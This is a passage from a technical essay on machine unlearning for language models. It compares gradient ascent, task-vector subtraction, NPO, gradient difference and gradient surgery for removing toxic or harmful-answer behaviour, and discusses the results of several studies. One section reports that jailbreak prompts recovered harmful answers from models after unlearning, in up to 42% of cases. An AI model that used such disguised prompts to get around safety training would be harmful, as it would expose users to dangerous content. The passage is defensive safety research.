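The fine-tuning theorem shows that the loss converges, but not that the weights do. In the one-weight model, the loss approaches zero only as θ goes to infinity, so the task vector keeps getting longer, though very slowly. θ is about 4.6 after 100 steps and about 9.2 after 10,000.

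More importantly, the theorem describes the fine-tuned copy, which the developer throws away, and does not limit the behaviour of θ − λτ. In the one-weight model, five steps of fine-tuning followed by subtraction with λ = 100 put the weight at −96, as far out as 100 steps of ascent. A large λ can wreck a model even when the fine-tuning converged perfectly. The protection comes partly from the slow growth of the task vector and partly from the developer's testing of the subtracted model, which rules out values of λ that do too much damage.

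### When subtraction spares other abilities

A short task vector could still point in a direction that damages everything else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), define the condition under which this doesn't happen and call it weight disentanglement. For a single subtracted vector it requires that

f(x; θ − λτ) = f(x; θ) for every input x outside the forget domain

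where f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x. The forget domain is the set of inputs that belong to the unwanted task. With several vectors, each may change the output only on inputs from its own task.

If the condition held exactly, subtraction would not change the model's behaviour outside the forget domain. It might still leave some of the unwanted behaviour in place, because the condition doesn't restrict what the model does inside that domain. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues state that a model can be disentangled and still perform badly on a task.

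They used CLIP, a family of models that match images to descriptions, to measure how close real models come to meeting the condition. On each of two image tasks, they compared the predictions of a model with only that task's vector added and a model with both vectors added. The disentanglement error is the rate at which these predictions differ, summed over the two tasks. It was very small close to the original weights and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1, which they say is why the best coefficient is usually below 1.

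An older explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves as a linear function of them. Reversing a change in the weights would then exactly reverse its effect on the output, and subtraction would not affect any answer that fine-tuning had left unchanged.

This symmetry can fail in a non-linear network. Suppose one unit outputs w when w is positive and 0 otherwise, and w starts at −0.5. Fine-tuning lowers w to −1.5, and the output stays at 0. Subtraction with λ = 1 raises w to 0.5, and the output changes from 0 to 0.5. A developer who found no side effects in the fine-tuned copy would still have to test the subtracted model.

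Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the linear explanation by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the original weights and applying the same task vectors. When they added eight vectors to the smallest model, average accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the real network, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. But subtraction worked better in the linear version, where accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 14.8% instead of 24.0%, with almost the same accuracy on the control task. The linear version also had a lower disentanglement error, which supports the link between disentanglement and successful subtraction.

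Networks seem to acquire disentanglement during pre-training, the first stage of training on general data. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the smallest model still reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks after fine-tuning, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about chance. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that researchers don't yet understand which features of the training data or algorithm produce disentanglement.

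The definition fits image tasks better than it fits behaviours. It assumes that tasks have separate inputs, such as photographs of cars for one and photographs of handwritten digits for another. But a rude model and a polite one can receive the same question about history, so that question falls inside the forget domain even though the model must still answer it well. The definition isn't useful in this case, because the aim is to change the tone of the answer and keep the facts.

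### Shared features and related tasks

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a reason why some models are disentangled. If two tasks use entirely separate internal features, changing the weights for one cannot affect the other. They prove this under the linear approximation, in which subtracting τ leaves the output on x unchanged exactly when

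τ·∇f(x; θ) = 0

After one step of fine-tuning, τ is the gradient on the forget set multiplied by −η. Disentanglement then depends on whether that gradient overlaps with the gradient of an ordinary output, which also determines the side effects of ascent. When the change is small, a disentangled model would therefore tolerate a short ascent run as well as it tolerates subtraction.

Liu, Yin and colleagues concede that fully separate features are rare in practice and that their guarantee fails when tasks share features. As evidence of separation, they note that the columns of a CLIP model's weight matrices are almost at right angles to each other. I think this is weak evidence, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are also almost at right angles.

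Whether subtraction works also depends on how the tasks are related. Li and colleagues analyse the simplified transformer mentioned above, in which every task is a yes-or-no question about a pattern in the input. They call two tasks irrelevant if their patterns are unrelated, aligned if learning one helps with the other, and contradictory if learning one hurts the other. They prove that subtraction can make the model fail one task and keep the other if the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory, provided that λ isn't too large. For aligned tasks, the proof covers only cases where the similarity is limited, and in those cases the proven result doesn't require subtraction.

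These results are weaker evidence about unlearning than they may appear. The simplified model starts from random weights, so it begins without the ability that subtraction is supposed to remove. For irrelevant tasks, λ = 0 already satisfies the theorem, so the developer doesn't need to subtract anything.

Li and colleagues also tested a pre-trained image model on telling odd digits from even ones, with the digits coloured red or green. In the aligned pair of tasks, odd digits were mostly red in both datasets. In the contradictory pair, they were mostly red in one dataset and mostly green in the other. In the irrelevant pair, one dataset had no link between colour and parity. The researchers added the vector for the task they wanted to keep, subtracted λ times the vector for the other, and looked for the λ that gave the largest gap in accuracy.

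| Relationship | Best λ | Accuracy on kept task (%) | Accuracy on unwanted task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

In the irrelevant pair, the model ended up with no useful ability on the unwanted task, since guessing would give 50%. In the aligned pair, subtracting the vector by any amount did no better than leaving it out. The 5% accuracy in the contradictory pair does not show thorough removal, because reversing the model's answers would make 95% of them correct. The model had learned to rely on colour, which gave the wrong answer in the other dataset.

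Harmful instructions probably resemble the aligned case more than the irrelevant one. To explain how to make either poison or soap, a model has to understand the request, recall some chemistry and put the steps in order. If the forget set contains only competent answers to dangerous questions, the task vector may include much of the model's general ability to answer questions, and subtracting it would remove some of that ability. Toxic language may be easier to separate, because a model can describe a town or a battle without using insults.

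## Which plain method removes harmful behaviour better?

Two studies have compared plain gradient ascent with plain subtraction for removing an unwanted behaviour from a language model. The first, from 2022, tested them on GPT-2's toxic comments, and the second, from 2024, on OPT's and Llama 2's answers to dangerous questions. In both, ascent brought the measured harm almost to zero but left the models hardly able to write. Subtraction damaged the models far less but left more of the behaviour, especially in the 2024 study. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

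### Toxic comments in GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues made the earlier comparison in the paper that introduced task vectors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online reader comments from the Civil Comments dataset and subtracted as much of the task vector as their perplexity limit allowed. They also ran gradient ascent as a baseline. Each model then generated 1,000 texts from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", which makes toxic text more likely. They scored the texts with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier.

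| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Subtraction | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 0.03 | 17.2 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 50,000. A perplexity above ten billion means the model gives the tokens that actually come next far less probability than that. We can therefore learn very little about toxicity from the 0%, because a model in this state cannot write coherent text, toxic or not.

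The average toxicity score of 0.45 and the 0% rate of toxic outputs can both be correct. Detoxify gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and a text counts as toxic only if its score passes a threshold. The paper doesn't state the threshold, though 0.5 is a common choice. With that threshold, if every text scored about 0.45, the average would be 0.45 and none would count as toxic.

Ordinary text doesn't produce scores like these. In the other rows, the average is close to the share of toxic texts (0.56 and 57%, for example), as you would expect if most texts score near 0 or near 1. With a threshold of 0.5, at least half of the ascent model's texts must have scored between 0.4 and 0.5. My best guess is that the collapsed model produced much the same garbage every time, and that Detoxify gave this unfamiliar input a middling score. A misprint is also possible, because ascent scored 0.00 on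 the two smaller GPT-2 models. The paper doesn't explain the number, but the number isn't evidence that the model was still half toxic.

The last two rows of the table are controls. A random vector of the same length as the task vector changed nothing. The other control was fine-tuning on comments with a toxicity score below 0.2, which a developer with good examples might try first. It removed less toxicity than subtraction and raised perplexity more. But the difference in toxicity was 18 toxic texts out of 1,000 versus 8, which is only just more than chance would explain.

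Subtraction was also less effective on the smaller models. It reduced toxic outputs from 4.3% to 1.8% on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% on GPT-2 Small, where the change of 12 texts in 1,000 could easily be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also tested harder prompts, generating 25 continuations per prompt and looking at the most toxic one, which is closer to what a persistent user would see. Toxicity fell here too, but they report considerable room for improvement on the most provocative prompts.

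The paper's image experiments showed the same pattern. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ascent cut accuracy on the unwanted tasks further, to 3.9%, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

### Harmful answers in OPT and Llama 2

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, tested both methods on harmful answers to dangerous questions, a behaviour that matters more for safety. Their forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset that includes such questions and answers. After 1,000 training steps, they gave each model 100 questions from the forget set, 100 harmful questions not used in unlearning, and 100 ordinary questions. GPT-4, prompted with 21 labelled examples, judged whether the answers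 to the harmful questions were harmful.

They measured utility with perplexity and BLEURT. Perplexity here is how badly a separate GPT-2 model predicts the answers, so it measures how fluent the answers look. It isn't comparable to the perplexity that Ilharco and colleagues measured, which is how well the edited model itself predicts human text. BLEURT scores how close each answer is in meaning to the original model's answer, and higher is closer.

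| Model and method | Harmful, seen questions (%) | Harmful, unseen questions (%) | Perplexity, ordinary questions | BLEURT, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-2.7B**, original | 54 | 58 | 31.5 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 18.5 | 16.5 | 24.0 | −0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | above 1,000 | −1.98 |
| Subtraction | 29.5 | 23.5 | 37.6 | −1.43 |
| **Llama 2 7B**, original | 57 | 55 | 19.8 | 0.85 |
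| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 52 | 51 | 15.8 | −0.85 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 | 1 | above 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Subtraction | 35 | 39 | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| **Llama 2 13B**, original | 55.5 | 56.5 | 19.5 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 53 | 51 | 14.4 | −0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | above 1,000 | −2.02 |
| Subtraction | 37 | 38 | 26.4 | −1.25 |

With 100 questions, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about nine points, so subtraction's rates of 35% on seen questions and 39% on unseen ones are not meaningfully different. The gap between subtraction and ascent is far too large to be chance, and it appears in all three models.

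Most of gradient ascent's success probably comes from nonsense output again. The judge is instructed to count blank answers and random text without sensitive words as harmless. The models' perplexity was above 1,000 on both harmful and ordinary questions, which suggests that they produced many answers of both kinds. A refusal would also have counted as harmless, so the harmful rate does not distinguish a model that declines dangerous requests from one that no longer works.

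Subtraction left most of the behaviour in place in both Llama models, and it also affected ordinary answers. On Llama 2 7B, their perplexity more than tripled, to 72.2. If that is a simple average over 100 answers, a few garbled ones could account for it. Five answers at about 1,060 and 95 at 20 would be enough. Perplexity rose much less on the other two models. BLEURT fell a long way on all three, but it also fell after fine-tuning on safe answers, so a low score shows that the answers changed but not whether they got worse.

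Fine-tuning on safe answers did better than subtraction on OPT-2.7B by every measure in the table, but it barely changed the harmful rate on either Llama model. The OPT-2.7B result counts against the conclusion from GPT-2 that subtraction beats training on good examples. The better method seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also ranked five methods. The other two were ascent with mismatched answers and SKU, their own extension of subtraction. They averaged each method's rank for removal with its rank for utility. Plain ascent came first for removal and last for utility, so it averaged 3 on every model, ahead of subtraction at 3.5 or 4. I don't think anyone choosing a chatbot would agree with that order, because averaging ranks lets perfect removal make up for a model that cannot answer anything.

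### Why subtraction looks strong in one study and weak in the other

The studies' results are more similar than their headline numbers. Subtraction removed 83% of the toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large, 58% from GPT-2 Medium and 32% from GPT-2 Small. In the 2024 study, it removed between 29% and 59% of the harmful answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. GPT-2 Large is the outlier and the only GPT-2 model whose results appear in the paper's main text.

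Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the behaviour itself. Even with a provocative opening, GPT-2 Large wrote something toxic less than 5% of the time, so subtraction only had to strengthen its existing tendency to avoid toxic text. Llama 2 7B, however, gave harmful answers to more than half of the dangerous questions, and subtraction works less well on behaviours that are already strong in a model, as the image experiments showed. A dangerous question is also a direct request for harmful content, so a model that can still answer questions in general will tend to answer it, whereas there are many inoffensive ways to continue a comment about a controversy.

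Model size doesn't explain the difference. Subtraction became more effective as GPT-2 got larger, whereas Liu and colleagues got their biggest reductions on OPT-2.7B, the smallest model they tested. They used LoRA adapters for the Llama models but apparently not for OPT. An adapter may have been too limited to capture something as broad as answering harmful questions, although OPT differs from Llama in many other ways.

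The judges also measured different things. Detoxify responds to abusive language, so a polite and accurate recipe for poison would get a low toxicity score. GPT-4 judged the content of the answer and would count the recipe as harmful. One rate can't be converted into the other, and a method that mainly changes a model's tone would look much better under Detoxify than under GPT-4.

### Neither study tuned both methods

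Ilharco and colleagues tuned subtraction but not ascent. For ascent, they reused the settings for ordinary fine-tuning and reversed the sign of the loss. The appendix describes this setup for the image experiments, and the paper gives no separate settings for ascent on text. The comparison is therefore between the best of several subtracted models and the final model from a single ascent run, whose length and learning rate were chosen for ordinary fine-tuning.

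They may also have stopped tuning subtraction too early on the smallest model, GPT-2 Small. Its perplexity rose by only 0.1 points, well inside the 0.5-point limit, most likely because λ had reached 1, the largest value they tried. If so, a larger λ might have removed more toxicity while keeping perplexity within the limit.

The 2024 study seems to have tuned neither method. Its formula for subtraction is

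θ_new = θ − τ

with no λ, which is the same as fixing λ at 1. The description of the plain baseline doesn't mention a coefficient either. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* lists one learning rate, one batch size and one maximum number of steps for each model, shared by all the methods. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also subtracts the whole vector, so this isn't an isolated shortcut.

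A fixed λ of 1 probably hurt subtraction in different ways on different models. On OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 13B, ordinary answers stayed fairly fluent but many harmful ones remained, so a larger λ might have worked better. On Llama 2 7B, the ordinary answers were already worse. A smaller λ would probably have improved them but left even more of the harmful behaviour, so changing λ alone would not have fixed both problems.

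The learning rates may have mattered too. OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 13B were trained at 0.0002, twenty times the rate used for GPT-2. Ilharco and colleagues advise caution with high learning rates because, when they added task vectors together in image models, high rates hurt the combined model more than the individual fine-tuned ones. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so this concern applies mainly to OPT.

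Ascent ran for much longer than it needed to. On Llama 2 7B, it had cut the harmful rate on seen questions to 5% after 200 steps. The next 800 steps lowered the rate by only three more points, while perplexity kept rising steeply. The table reports the model after step 1,000. Stopping at step 200 would have given almost the same harmful rate and a less damaged model, though it may still have been too damaged to use. Subtraction needed the extra 800 steps, which lowered its harmful rate from 54% to 35%.

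Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings such as λ and the learning rate) as the weakness of task vectors, and failed unlearning or catastrophic collapse as the weakness of ascent. I think ascent is at least as sensitive to hyperparameters, since whether it collapses depends on the learning rate and the stopping point. Researchers just notice λ more because they can change it without retraining the model.

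### A fairer comparison

A fair test would plot harm against utility, with one point for each model produced by either method at each setting. For ascent, the researcher would save the model every few steps at several learning rates. For subtraction, they would train copies for several lengths of time and subtract each vector with many values of λ, including some above 1. The best points for each method would form a curve, and comparing the two curves would show which method leaves less harm for a given loss of utility.

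The two methods' curves might well cross. Ascent could be better for a developer who will accept no more than 5% harmful answers, and subtraction for one who will give up no more than a point or two on exam questions. A single result for each method cannot show whether the curves cross, and the ascent results in both studies are especially unhelpful because they come from models too damaged to use.

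The researcher should measure harm on unseen questions, using a judge that counts refusals, nonsense and harmful answers separately. The utility measure should include tasks with right answers, because fluent text can be useless. The researcher should also choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another, since picking the best of fifty models on the test questions would favour whichever method had more settings to try.

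Ilharco and colleagues plotted such curves for images. As λ grew, accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell faster than accuracy on ImageNet. With a random vector, the two fell at more similar rates. Subtraction beat ascent in the main table, but ascent did better in these experiments once its strength was adjustable too, by moving only part of the way towards the ascent-trained model. For toxic text they plotted curves only for subtraction, and the image result may not carry over to language models.

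### Tests on newer models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare plain ascent with plain subtraction on harmful behaviour in a newer language model. Several recent comparisons include both methods but focus on other problems. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) tests how well thirteen methods remove implicit knowledge, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark for multi-step reasoning and the recovery of forgotten material.

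In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) come close to comparing the two plain methods. They tested plain subtraction and negative preference optimization (NPO) on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. NPO is the variant of ascent whose updates shrink as the forget examples become unlikely. Both methods used 3,724 harmful questions with harmful reasoning and answers for training. The researchers report that both suppressed some jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request or talk the model into answering it) with a reasonable trade-off between safety and performance. They don't say whether either was better.

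*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative test, using four models intended for safe medical use. One version of each model was trained with ascent on 40,000 harmful examples plus a retain term, an extra part of the loss that here rewards good medical answers. Another version used SKU, so neither method was plain. The models had already had safety training, and before unlearning they gave harmful answers to fewer than 9% of undisguised dangerous questions. Ascent with the retain term reduced this to zero on all four models, while SKU reduced it to 6% or less.

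The ranking of the two methods reversed when Sasaki and colleagues wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts that neither method had used in training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on one of their two jailbreak sets, and the results on the other are similar.

| Model | Original | Medical training only | Ascent with retain term | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
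| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 6.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 7.0 |

After ascent with the retain term, three of the four models gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts more often than the original models did. This was largely due to the medical training, which weakened the existing safeguards even more on its own. Still, a model that gave no harmful answers to undisguised questions gave them to as many as 42% of the disguised ones. In the smallest Llama model, Sasaki and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts move the internal representation of a harmful question closer to that of ordinary text, where ascent has had less effect.

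SKU's advantage came with lower utility on some tasks. SKU and ascent with the retain term each scored higher on medical multiple-choice questions in two of the four models, but ascent with the retain term was clearly better at summarising patients' questions in all four. Because SKU adds several things to plain subtraction, its results can't show how plain subtraction would have done. They do cast doubt on the near-zero rates for ascent in the 2024 study, which Liu and colleagues measured only on direct questions.

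## Can gradient ascent be made cleaner?

Plain gradient ascent trains only on bad examples and raises the loss on them without limit. Some fixes add a second loss, which either preserves the model's other behaviour or trains the model towards a different answer. Others shrink the updates as the model forgets, or change their direction when they would make the model worse on ordinary text. Several fixes make ascent much cleaner, but some of the gentler ones leave much of the unwanted behaviour in the model.

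### Adding a retain term

The simplest repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. This method, gradient difference, minimises

L(θ) = c·L_R(θ) − (1 − c)·L_F(θ)

where L_R and L_F are the cross-entropy losses on the retain and forget sets. The weight c lies between 0 and 1. Setting c = 0 gives plain ascent, c = 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and the usual choice is 0.5.

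The alternative is to penalise the model for moving away from the original:

L(θ) = −L_F(θ) + α·Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here α is a weight, and p₀ and p are the original and current models' probabilities for the next token at each position in the retain answers. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same.

The gradient of the ordinary retain loss with respect to the token scores is p − e, where p is the model's next-token distribution and e has a 1 for the token that comes next in the retain text and 0 elsewhere. This loss trains the model towards that one token from the first step, even if ascent has done no damage yet. The gradient of the KL penalty is p − p₀, where p₀ is the original model's distribution. It starts at zero, grows as the model drifts, and pulls the whole distribution back, including the probabilities of other good wordings. This may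 be why Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary loss on normal data did not preserve performance well, while the KL penalty worked best.

Neither term bounds the forget loss. Suppose c = 0.5 and the forget loss rises from 2 to 60, a level that Yao and colleagues observed. The combined objective still improves as long as the retain loss rises by less than 58, yet a rise of only 5 would multiply perplexity by about 150.

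On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent collapsed with or without a retain loss. When they unlearned 1% of the invented authors, both versions peaked after six gradient steps and then deteriorated sharply. When they unlearned 5% or 10%, neither version reached a forget quality of 0.05, their threshold for meaningful forgetting. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

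The same thing can happen with toxic language. Zheng and Wang, in *Detoxification via Gradient Surgery*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on ToxiGen, a dataset that includes subtle hate speech, and then applied gradient difference. The average toxicity score fell from 0.228 to 0.133, but the model was ruined even with a retain term. Its perplexity per word on Wikipedia text rose from 242 to 13,248.

### Training towards a replacement answer

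Ascent alone doesn't specify what should replace a bad answer, so Yao and colleagues add a loss that does:

L_rdn = Σ (1/|Y|) Σ L(x, y)

The outer sum runs over the harmful prompts x, and the inner sum over a set Y of harmless answers taken from the normal data. L(x, y) is the cross-entropy loss on answer y to prompt x. The answers are unrelated to the prompts, so a question about hurting someone might be paired with a sentence about the capital of Australia. The method keeps one of gradient ascent's main advantages, which is that nobody has to write good replies to the harmful prompts.

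The full update combines this mismatch loss with ascent and the KL penalty:

θ ← θ + ε₁∇L_F − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_KL

Each of the three ε values sets the strength of one part. Yao and colleagues compared runs with and without the mismatch loss, keeping the penalty in both. In the table, each arrow goes from the run without the mismatch loss to the run with it. The quality score comes from a reward model, which rates answers as a person might, and higher is better.

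| Model | Harmful replies, unseen prompts (%) | Diversity of those replies | Quality on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 3 → 7 | 0.10 → 0.82 | −3.84 → −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | 4 → 4 | 0.27 → 0.22 | −3.28 → −2.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 → 3 | 0.96 → 0.17 | −4.25 → −3.44 |

The mismatch loss improved quality on all three models. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, helps it stay coherent. But the improvement may be partly noise. The unlearned OPT-1.3B scored 0.62 above the original, which they attribute to random sampling, and the gains from the mismatch loss are not much larger. Replies to harmful prompts became varied text only on the smallest model.

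Liu and colleagues got a worse result when they tested ascent with random mismatched answers on Llama 2 7B. The model still gave harmful answers to 3.5% of seen questions and 5% of unseen ones, compared with 2% and 1% after plain ascent. Perplexity was still above 1,000 on both harmful and ordinary questions, little better than with plain ascent.

The two studies disagree even though they used the same model and datasets. Liu and colleagues may have left out the KL penalty, since their short description of this baseline mentions the random answers but not the penalty. Another possible reason is that a reward model can miss large changes in a model's answers. In Yao and colleagues' run on Llama 2 7B, the quality score ended close to the original model's, but similarity to the original answers fell from −0.42 to −1.32.

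Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about authors they were meant to forget tended to say it about common knowledge too, although a refusal seems a more natural replacement than a random sentence.

### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the missing upper limit directly. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

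L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)])

Here π(y) is the probability the current model gives to a whole answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The number β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original.

A forget set contains only rejected answers, so Zhang and colleagues deleted the y_w term. They also replaced 1/β with 2/β. With r = π(y)/π₀(y), the loss for one forget example is

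L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The developer minimises this. As r shrinks towards zero the loss approaches zero, so there is no endless reward for making an answer rarer. To get the gradient, note that π₀ is fixed, so ∇(r^β) = β·r^β·∇log π. The chain rule then gives

∇L_NPO = W·∇log π, where W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

The cross-entropy loss is −log π, so stepping against ∇log π is plain gradient ascent on the loss. NPO therefore takes the plain ascent step multiplied by a weight W. At the start r = 1 and W = 1, so the first step is the same as in plain ascent. After that, W falls as the answer becomes less likely.

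| β | W when the answer is half as likely as before | W when it is a hundredth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

As β goes to 0, r^β goes to 1 for any positive r, so W goes to 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. The loss, (2/β) log(1 + r^β), likewise approaches log r plus a constant that doesn't affect training.

Even a β of 0.1 can slow gradient ascent substantially, because r compares whole answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and each becomes 10% less likely, r is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and W falls to 0.52. If each token becomes half as likely, W is about 0.002. At the same β, W therefore falls much sooner for a long answer than for a short one.

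In the earlier three-token example, five steps of ascent cut the probability of "Gun" from 0.70 to 0.017, and ascent was still lowering its score at 98% of full strength. At that point, NPO with β = 1 would lower the score at about 5% of full strength. NPO limits how far ascent goes on each example, but it pushes in the same direction, so the probability that "Gun" loses still goes to the same other tokens, including "Poison".

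Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal forget examples, the distance from the starting weights under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 roughly doubles the distance under NPO but increases it about a hundredfold under ascent. In the one-weight model, the fine-tuning stage of subtraction showed the same slow growth. NPO therefore gives ascent much of the protection against overlong training that subtraction gets from fine-tuning, although the weights still drift under both methods if training never stops.

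When Zhang and colleagues unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B Chat, only versions of NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. The unlearned model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors instead of gibberish.

### When forgetting and retaining pull in opposite directions

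Adding two losses can still go wrong if one gradient is much larger than the other. This is likely in unlearning because a trained model is already near the minimum of its retain loss, where gradients are small, while ascent keeps the forget gradient large.

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, rescale both gradients to length one before combining them. If g_R and g_F are the gradients of the retain and forget losses, the method, normalised gradient difference, updates the weights by

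θ ← θ − η(g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖)

For a small enough step, this both lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. If φ is the angle between them, the retain loss changes by about −η‖g_R‖(1 − cos φ) and the forget loss by about +η‖g_F‖(1 − cos φ), so the first change is negative and the second positive whenever φ is not zero.

Zheng and Wang use gradient surgery, also known as PCGrad, which acts only when the two objectives conflict. They treat forgetting as a loss to be lowered, with gradient h = −g_F. If h·g_R is negative, each gradient loses the part that opposes the other:

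h′ = h − (h·g_R/‖g_R‖²)g_R
g_R′ = g_R − (g_R·h/‖h‖²)h

The update then subtracts η(h′ + g_R′) from the weights. To see what each rule does, suppose a model has two weights, with g_R = (1, 0) and g_F = (3, −4), so the forget gradient g_F is five times as long as g_R.

| Rule | Direction subtracted from the weights | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, equal weights | (−2, 4) | +2η | +22η |
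| Normalised gradient difference | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.4η | +2η |
| Gradient surgery | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64η | +16η |

Gradient difference damages the retained material here even though it has a retain term. The other two rules, surgery and normalisation, avoid this damage. For steps of equal length, surgery produces faster forgetting and normalisation lowers the retain loss more.

All of this assumes small steps, so Jin and colleagues also choose the learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, they measure the retain loss slightly ahead of and behind the current weights, fit a parabola to the values and pick the step that minimizes the retain loss. On Phi-1.5, a small open model, their method with a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 failed to remove the material it was meant to forget, while a fixed rate of 0.0001 cut the score on retained questions from 100% to about 50%. The automatic rate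 kept that score at 75%.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods by unlearning 10% of TOFU. Each cell below shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, first on forgotten material, where overlap should be low, and then on retained material, where it should be high. Before unlearning, every model scored 1.00 on both.

| Model | Gradient difference, c = 0.9 | Gradient difference, c = 0.5 | NPO | Normalised gradient difference |
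|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

Normalised gradient difference did well on four of the five models. On Llama 2 7B, it kept 40 points more of the retained answers than gradient difference with equal weights. The Mistral result was close to perfect by these measures. On Llama 2 7B, however, the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers about retained authors, worsened from 0.49 to 0.33, slightly below the 0.36 for equal weights.

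The formula Jin and colleagues give for NPO has no retain term, whereas every other method in the table has one. NPO's poor result therefore doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues.

For toxic language, Zheng and Wang report that surgery gave a better balance between toxicity and utility than gradient difference did. Their best overall results came from combining surgery with a loss that favours a safe reply over the toxic one. These results support surgery as a technique, but the safe replies are the kind of good example that ascent is supposed to work without.

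Another way to reduce conflict is to leave most of the weights alone. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, give each weight the score

|g_F| / (|g_R| + ε)

where g_F and g_R are now the gradients for that single weight and ε is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. A high score means that the weight matters much more to the forget set than to the retain set. They add a little random noise to the highest-scoring weights, to get training moving where gradients have become tiny, and then train only those weights with whichever unlearning loss the developer prefers.

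The gain from training only selected weights depends on that loss. With gradient difference on 10% of TOFU, training all the weights reduced the share of key facts the model got right from 95% to 31% for forgotten authors, and from 96% to 60% for retained ones. Training only the selected weights reduced them to 58% and 78%, so it spared the retained authors largely by forgetting less. On WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about hacking, both versions of gradient difference ended at 25%, about chance, and both ended at 58% on general exam questions.

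### What the repairs leave unsolved

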